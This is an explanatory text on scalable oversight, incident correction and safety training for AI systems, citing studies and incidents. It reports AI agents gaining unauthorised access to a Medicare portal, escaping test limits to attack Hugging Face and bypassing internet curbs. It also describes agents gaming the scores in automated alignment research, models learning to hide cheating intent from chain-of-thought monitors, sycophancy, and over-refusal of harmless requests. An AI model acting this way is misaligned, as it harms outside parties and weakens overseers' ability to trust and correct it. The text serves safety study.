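The simplest aid is a critique. One model answers a question, a second model looks for mistakes in the answer, and a person checks the second model's objections before deciding. A reviewer might never notice that a program fails when a customer has no address, but once a critique identifies that case, she can test it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critiques also included some invented problems, so reviewers can't rely on them without checking.

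Elasky and colleagues tested critiques with AI judges, which had to decide whether a stronger model had solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. In three of the five pairs of models they compared, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough. Five pairs are too few for a general rule, and people may not respond to critiques as AI judges do. But an organisation can test both conditions on its own reviewers before it pays for a critic.

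AI critics can also miss faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash detected 93.5 percent of faulty mathematical solutions when the final answer was wrong, but 83 percent when it was right. A person who knows the expected result is also likely to check the working less closely when the final answer matches it.

### Debate between models

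In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The opposing model is meant to point out flaws in a false argument that the judge could recognise but could not have found alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one answer and the participant could question it. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is not a significant change.

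This is encouraging, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. The groups finished 9 points apart, which could be chance with about 100 people per experiment. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. This inconsistency matters because AI judges would be the obvious way to use debate on millions of outputs.

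How much debate helps also depends on what the judge can already see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate did best in experiments where the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. The advantage shrank when the judge had the text too, which suggests some of the benefit came from finding the relevant passage. Debate could still help someone reviewing a 300-page report, but it would help less if the reviewer had read everything and didn't understand it.

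Debate also takes time. The debates that Carro and colleagues used have up to 600 words, which would take up to two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The invented service allows only 2 minutes for a whole review. Debate makes sense for a few difficult decisions, but using it for every flagged answer would make the shortage of reviewers worse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production.

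### When the model outgrows its overseer

A method that works now may fail as the overseen model improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the size of the gap matters, using AI models as both overseers and opponents. They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 1 game in 11, since

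1 ÷ (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11

A model's general rating doesn't determine how well it performs a particular kind of oversight. Engels and colleagues therefore had models of different strengths play four games against each other, and fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

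| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7 percent |
| Mafia | Identify a player secretly working against the group | 13.5 percent |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4 percent |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50 percent of the time. The estimates also assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to work, so if each of three steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time. The estimated success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

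These numbers don't predict how well people would oversee a real system. The games were simple, the models misbehaved because Engels and colleagues told them to, and AI played both sides. The differences between games are more informative. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, stronger models improved more as attackers than as overseers because they produced more working backdoors, not because they hid them better.

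### Splitting a task into parts

People may be able to check the pieces of a task that is too hard for them as a whole. Xu and colleagues had a model break each question into an average of about nine smaller ones, answer them, and give a confidence level for each answer. People then answered the smaller questions where the model's confidence was below 80 percent, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

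On the questions where the AI had been least confident, this raised accuracy by 10 points for fact-finding and 25 points for questions about long texts. It lowered accuracy by about 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and made no difference on deception. The figures for each type are rough because the total was fewer than 200 questions.

The failure on deception came from how the model divided the task. When the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and none about the AI's behaviour. Somebody who understands the whole task therefore has to check how the model divided it.

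Even with a good division, the result depends on the quality of each check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim from how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Suppose both rates are 10 percent and a false claim always passes when the person makes a mistake. Then 19 percent of false claims survive one check (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), and 0.7 percent survive three independent ones.

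But that assumes the mistakes are independent. If the reviewer gets 10 percent of the checks wrong because she doesn't understand the subject, she will make the same mistakes all three times, and about 10 percent of false claims will still get through. Repeating a check works well against inattention, but mistakes caused by lack of knowledge require a different reviewer or a different kind of check.

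### Outputs that a program can verify

For some tasks, a reviewer can ask for an output that a program can check. A programmer might require code that passes a set of tests, and a mathematician might ask for a proof in a formal language, so that software can verify every step. The reviewer then doesn't have to follow the code or the proof, but she still has to decide whether the tests or the formal statement describe what she wanted.

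*FormalJudge* (2026) applies this idea to the records of AI agents that may have deceived their users. A model extracts simple facts from the record, and a logic program checks whether those facts together break a rule. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents grew more capable. With the logic program, a small judge still did well on agents about ten times its size, and far better than the best ordinary judge. But the model can extract a fact wrongly, and the logic program can't detect a kind of deception its rules don't cover.

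Tests have a similar gap. In the backdoor game, the attacker's program had to pass all its original tests and still give a wrong result for one input the attacker had chosen. A formal proof can cover every possible input, but it establishes only the stated property. A proof that a payment program never loses money doesn't show that it pays the right person.

### Where checking is easier than producing

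Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check 83 × 97 in a minute. A completed timetable, a formal proof, and a factual claim with a link to a reliable source are also easier to check than to produce. In each case, the reviewer knows what conditions a correct answer must meet and can test for them without repeating the search that produced the answer.

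Checking work is often as hard as producing it when the reviewer has to establish that something is absent. One working attack proves that a program is insecure, but a reviewer who finds none may not have thought of the right one. A reviewer can notice that a legal opinion leaves out a relevant case only if she knows the case or searches for it. Strategic advice and new scientific theories are also hard to check, because the evidence that would show whether they are right may not exist for years.

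The same service can produce both kinds of output. If the invented service gives the maximum dose of a common painkiller and links to the official leaflet, a reviewer without medical training can check the dose against the leaflet in seconds. If it tells a user that her chest pain doesn't need a doctor, the reviewer needs medical knowledge and may also need facts about the user that aren't in the conversation.

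## Correcting a system after harm is found

When a harmful output gets past the reviewers, the company can still prevent others like it by changing the system. One change affects every later output, so correction can scale to volumes that reviewers can't read. Suppose the invented service converts a unit wrongly in 1 percent of its answers, or 100,000 a day. Retraining that halves this rate would prevent 50,000 wrong answers a day, or about 18 million a year. Finding 50,000 errors a day by reading answers at random would take 25,000 reviewers, who would have to read 5 million answers a day between them and recognise every error.

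Retraining can spread a new mistake just as widely, though, and a company can't begin to correct a failure until it knows about it.

### From the first complaint to a repair

Correction has six steps: noticing the failure, reproducing it, containing the damage, repairing the system, checking the repair, and looking for related failures.

Suppose the service recommends a dangerous combination of two drugs 3 times a day, and neither its monitor nor its reviewers recognise the danger. The company then has to wait for a complaint. If each bad answer has a 2 percent chance of leading to one, the first complaint will come after 50 bad answers on average (1 ÷ 0.02), or about 17 days. If the service made the same mistake only 3 times a year, the first complaint would still come after an average of 50 bad answers, but that would take about 17 years. Doubling the chance of a complaint would halve both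 the delay and the number of people who receive the advice.

Engineers next try to reproduce the failure. A model's answers to the same request vary, so this can take many tries. If the failure occurs once in 100 tries, they need about 300 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. They may also need the rest of the conversation and the exact version of the model.

While it looks for the cause, the company can limit further harm, for instance by making the system refuse all questions about combining medicines. This blocks useful answers too, so it works best as a temporary measure. The company can also warn people who have already received the harmful advice.

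After the repair, the engineers repeat the original request. If the system failed 1 time in 100 before the repair, 300 safe answers in a row don't show an improvement, because by the rule of three they show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. The engineers need 3,000 safe answers in a row to show that the rate has probably fallen at least tenfold. They also have to test unrelated requests, because the repair may have damaged something else.

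The last step, looking for related failures, is the easiest to skip. The complaint covers only the failure that someone noticed. The same service may also recommend other dangerous combinations, or the same two drugs under their brand names or in another language.

### Fast repairs and broad ones

Companies have four main ways to repair a system. The speeds in this table are rough.

| Repair | Speed | What it affects |
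|---|---|---|
| Block a pattern | Minutes to hours | Only text that matches the pattern |
| Change the instructions | Hours | Every conversation, but the model may not always follow them |
| Withdraw the version | About a day | Everything the new version changed, good or bad |
| Retrain | Days to weeks | Possibly a whole class of failures, and perhaps behaviour that nobody meant to change |

A filter that blocks every answer containing both drug names would stop the reported failure within the hour. But it would miss answers that use brand names or misspellings, and it would block answers that warn against the combination. The company could instead add a warning to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version didn't have the fault. Retraining can teach a model something more general than the examples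 it learns from, but the company has to test which other cases it covers.

All of these repairs require the company to control the copy people use. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download and keep them. The company can release a corrected version, but it can't recall the old one or make people switch. It also can't see what other people's copies produce, so it may never learn of the harm those copies cause.

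Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well different repairs extend to failures they weren't built for. They studied jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, they had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of a single successful example. They used the imitations to build five defences, then tested each defence on new attacks of the same kind and on unseen variants. For example, one kind of attack disguised requests with a simple letter-shifting cipher or numeric codes, and its unseen variant used Morse code.

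Filters that looked for patterns in the text cut the success of the original attacks more than fifteenfold but were much less effective against the variants. The best defence was a retrained classifier, a separate model that screens each request before the chatbot receives it. It reduced the success rate by 99.6 percent for the original attacks and by 93.6 percent for the variants, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Attacks succeeded against this classifier about 12 percent of the time when it was retrained without the imitations, compared with 1.3 percent when it was retrained with all of them.

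So one example can be enough for a fairly broad repair, although the variants still succeeded about 6 percent as often as before. Real attackers might do better because they can study the repair and adapt to it, whereas Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance. The experiment also assumed that somebody would notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues consider this approach better suited to failures that each do little damage, since it may be inadequate on its own when a single output can cause substantial harm.

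### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong with the update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

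OpenAI ran several checks before the release:

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Standard tests, including tests of behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems, but its hands-on testing didn't explicitly check for it. Some of the experts were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because results elsewhere were good, a decision it later called wrong.

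The user trial had much the same weakness as the training. OpenAI uses such trials to measure ratings, preferences and usage. A model that has learned to earn approval should do well in a trial that measures approval, whether it earns it by helping people or by flattering them. The experts' judgement was vaguer, but it depended less on what the training had rewarded.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback showed that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

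The first repair came about three days after the first users received the update, and the full withdrawal took about five. That was fast, probably because the flattery was common and easy to see in ordinary conversations. Three days of use would be much less likely to reveal a failure that affected one answer in a million. The rollback did not help people who had already acted on what the model told them.

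Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if it couldn't measure them precisely. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testers, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. OpenAI published this account days after the rollback, too early to show whether the changes worked. It acknowledged that its tests wouldn't catch everything and that problems would keep appearing in real use.

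### Slow discovery in two agent incidents

On the morning of 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June UTC), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages that the government released to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
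|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident by reviewing what it described as billions of training and test runs. It emailed the agency 29 days later, but the message went to an inbox for security tips from the public and sat there for almost 36 hours. The detection delay was longer for the agency than for OpenAI. OpenAI could restrict its own agents by 12 August, but the agency could not fix its portal until it read the email in September.

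OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, criticised the company's delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

The same summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. The staff on call investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, the company spent two days closing the weaknesses it had found, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet by another route. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

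An alert shortens the detection delay only if the person who reads it understands what it means. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, after a new alert and an exchange of evidence. OpenAI (2026) announced the link a day later. It has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

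On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in part of the training of its latest models, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, another agent got round restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Pauses like these contain a problem while engineers look for a repair, but they don't fix it.

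### Legal deadlines for reporting

Some laws now limit how long a developer can wait before reporting a serious incident to the authorities. The main ones are the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| Law | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Takes practical effect with the postponed high-risk rules, in December 2027 and August 2028 |
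| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | Applies since August 2025 |
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happens. If a 15-day limit had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI learned of the breach. A company that searches its records less thoroughly also has fewer incidents to report.

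California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the breach, in which the agent read files on a statistics portal, probably wouldn't have qualified anyway. A report to a regulator also doesn't necessarily reach the organisation that the agent broke into.

### Letting AI systems do the repairs

AI may be able to speed up repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then build on its own results and those of the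 other agents.

The scoring discouraged narrow fixes. Each kind of failure had three to five tests, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers). A method that closed 60 percent of the gap to a perfect result on two tests and none of it on a third would score 40 percent with an ordinary average but zero with a geometric mean. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further test was completely hidden from them. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

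For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model's result on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations. When the agents could improve their score on only one test, the gains did not carry over to other tests, just as a filter that recognises only one attack misses others.

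The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed something. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a company can afford many more attempts by agents.

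In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, while the released version scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its data, so the model may have improved less in general than its score suggests.

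Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported, but the count includes only cheating that their monitor detected.

This kind of automation speeds up the repair, but somebody still has to notice the failure and build good tests for it. The ten failures were a favourable case because good tests already existed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome than failing to find a repair, in which research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect, leaving the developer confident in a system that is still unsafe.

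### Training against a detector

A company that monitors a system for harmful outputs can also use the monitor in training, by penalising whatever it flags. This can reduce harm, but it can also make the monitor a poor measure of how much harm remains.

Suppose a model produces 100 harmful outputs in a test, and a monitor with a 90 percent catch rate flags 90 of them. The company trains the model against the monitor until it flags only 9. At least three different things could have happened:

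| Effect of training | Harmful outputs left | Flagged | New catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of harmful output fell equally | 10 | 9 | 90 percent |
| Only the kinds that the monitor recognises fell | 19 | 9 | 47 percent |
| As above, but the model learned to disguise 40 of them instead of stopping | 59 | 9 | 15 percent |

The monitor's figures look the same in every row. In the second row, training has removed the failures the monitor could recognise and left the rest, without the model learning to hide anything. To tell the cases apart, the company needs a separate check that played no part in the training. The check becomes less independent even if the company only uses its scores to choose between repaired models. Chen and colleagues used their hidden test in this way, so they relied on the simulated conversations for a result that had not influenced their choice of model.

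The problem is especially serious for monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI found that such a monitor was very good at flagging coding agents that tried to cheat on software tests. But if training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, a model may learn to leave out its intention to cheat and still cheat. OpenAI has seen this happen in experiments, so its policy is not to grade the chain of thought in training.

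OpenAI accidentally broke its policy against grading models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL). *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated scan found such grading in part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

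Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the findings, mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The evidence would still fit a model that had occasionally mentioned dangerous goals in its reasoning and learned to stop mentioning them, but the reviewer considered this unlikely. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes for three of its models. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the mistake weakened Anthropic's safety case less because that case relied little on reading the models' reasoning.

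If a model learns to leave things out of its reasoning, the failure may be difficult to correct even after a company finds it. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so later models could learn to do the same.

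## Preventing harmful outputs during training

A developer can make harmful outputs rarer without anyone reading them, because each training example affects more than one output. A language model uses the same weights to calculate the probability of every answer, so training that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

Let **a** be the direction that raises the log probability of answer A fastest as the weights change, and **b** the same for answer B. A small training step of size η along **a** changes the log probability of B by about

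η × (**a** · **b**)

The dot product **a** · **b** is large if the same changes to the weights make both answers more likely, and near zero if the answers depend on the weights in unrelated ways. Training a model to refuse one request for help with burglary will therefore probably make it refuse similar requests. It may also make the model refuse people who are locked out of their own homes. Training takes many steps, so developers have to test how far the effect spreads.

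If training cut the invented service's rate of seriously harmful answers from one in a million to one in 10 million, its reviewers would need more than four years of samples without such an answer to confirm the drop. Researchers instead use requests likely to produce harmful answers, so that failures are common enough to count.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Most of a model's knowledge comes from *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data would prevent a model from learning about it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a public set of questions on related biology as a safer stand-in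 for testing knowledge of biological weapons.

One filter for pretraining data first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords. A small classifier then judged whether to remove each of these documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had found, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

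The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge possible answers one at a time, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. This resistance is especially useful for models with published weights, which a developer can't recall. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, since the public question set and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make.

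Filtering dangerous information out of training data does not stop a model from using that information when someone puts it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, largely prevented this. No combination of safeguards withstood retraining combined with dangerous text in the prompt. Filtering therefore offers less protection when an agent can search the web.

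A filter can also remove individual tokens and leave the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the models were far smaller than leading ones. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, so it also removed some useful knowledge.

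Filtering training data requires someone to name the dangerous subjects before training starts, so it cannot address harms that nobody has thought of. It is also the wrong tool for some known harms. If a developer removed all text about a dangerous combination of two drugs, the model could not warn anyone against it.

### Building conduct into early training

Filtering training data seems to work less well for conduct, such as refusing to help with a crime. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive or try to help a criminal without such knowledge. A model may even need to have read about harmful behaviour to recognise it.

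Maini, Goyal and colleagues found evidence for this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), using models with 1.7 billion weights. They pretrained each model on a different mixture of text, then gave it ordinary safety training followed by a short round of training on mathematics. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
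|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 percent |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 percent |
| Safest text, plus riskier text rewritten to explain the dangers | 33.6 percent |
| As above, plus examples of refusals | 25.1 percent |
| As above, plus lessons on why things are harmful | 20.0 percent |

They also inserted a special marker into harmful passages during pretraining. When the model later wrote an answer, the system discarded the half of the model's candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. With all these measures, the success rate was 8.4 percent.

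The effect of the round of mathematics training shows why early training may be worthwhile. Before that round, all the models refused most harmful requests. The mathematics data contained nothing harmful, yet training on it nearly quadrupled the success rate of harmful requests for the model pretrained on ordinary web text. When Maini and colleagues introduced the marker only after pretraining, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded.

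Timing within pretraining also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began with only safe text and added the rewritten text and refusals at different points. Without the marker-based search, models straight out of pretraining were safest when the additions began 20 or 60 percent of the way through. Models that saw only safe text were again the least safe. The two studies share researchers and data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

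Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard ability tests. However, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that their released model is less useful in general than its ordinary counterpart, and calls repeating the process for every new model prohibitively expensive.

An approach that takes fewer resources is to add training text about how AI systems behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, generated documents in which AI systems face a difficult choice and act well, and made these about 1 percent of the training text. They tested the models on questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developer or avoiding shutdown. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent. Filtering out most text about AI reduced it only to 31 percent.

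The improvement extended to questions for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents, where the share of misaligned choices fell from 40 to 6 percent. It also lasted through later training. After that training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained without them. Average scores on tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the models were too weak to attempt long tasks, and behaving well throughout a long task is much harder than choosing the better of two described actions.

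### When later training conflicts with earlier lessons

Adding the documents near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer can try this approach without restarting pretraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well such late additions hold up in models with up to 110 billion weights. They invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading ships, and trained one model on 190 million tokens about a charter for sharing the work fairly.

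The researchers then trained the model on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured price over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

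Rules without demonstrations helped, but they were also too unreliable for a developer to depend on. In another experiment, the example decisions covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never read the charter.

Most of these results come from single training runs on a simple task, and AI companies may have better methods. Baines and colleagues cite posts in which OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear after training in reasoning, but Anthropic found that they could survive later reinforcement learning.

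### Training on ratings and written principles

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a developer uses a limited number of human judgements to train a model on far more outputs than people could rate. People choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, such that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

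1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores answer A 2 points higher than answer B, people should prefer A 88 percent of the time. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At 4 minutes a pair, the hypothetical service's 100 reviewers could compare 50,000 pairs in five days. Those comparisons would influence all 10 million answers the service gives each day.

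Written principles can extend human judgement further. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. An AI model then replaces human raters, using the principles to choose the better answer in each pair. People have to write the principles and check how the model applies them, but they don't have to judge every pair.

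Both methods can also spread mistakes. Random errors by raters tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but shared ones do not. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one. The reward model will then score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually penalise the main model for moving too far from its original behaviour, with a penalty of strength β. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by

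e^(0.41 ÷ β)

With β = 0.1, the raters' 60 percent preference for the wrong answer raises its odds about 58-fold. A model that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the wrong one 98 percent of the time afterward. The GPT-4o update that flattered users may have involved a similar process, since OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up ratings to its training.

### Steering a model away from an unwanted trait

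Training data can teach a model something useful and something unwanted at the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate the two. In a simple test, their training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They added an instruction to the training prompts, such as "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model wrote in capitals but answered in English. They suggest that the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, so there was less pressure during training to change its general habits.

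*Persona Vectors*, a paper that Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others released in July 2025, applies a similar idea to a model's internal activity. The researchers record this activity while the model gives answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and answers that do not. The difference between the two averages is a vector **v**. During further training, they add a multiple of it to the activity **h** at one layer:

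**h** + α**v**

To prevent an unwanted trait, a developer can add a vector for that trait to the model during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the model then no longer has to move towards the trait to fit the data. The developer removes the vector after training.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three open models, using training data full of sycophancy or made-up facts. Without steering, the models scored between 89 and 100 percent on the relevant trait. At the strongest setting tested, α = 3, they scored 28 to 76 percent for sycophancy and 70 to 95 percent for made-up facts, so the method only partly prevented the traits. A stronger setting might have worked better, since in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) a value of 5 worked better than 1, although the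 two papers' scales may not be comparable.

Steering during training barely changed the models' general knowledge, but it did change how often they refused harmful requests. In one model, steering against made-up facts cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 72 to 4 percent, perhaps mostly by undoing damage from the training data. In another, steering against sycophancy raised that share from 8 to 12 percent. Results on different safety tests often moved in opposite directions. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be chance. Even so, a developer who tested only general knowledge and the trait being steered against would have missed the large changes.

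### Refusals of harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. Rathi and Radford taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other requests notably more often.

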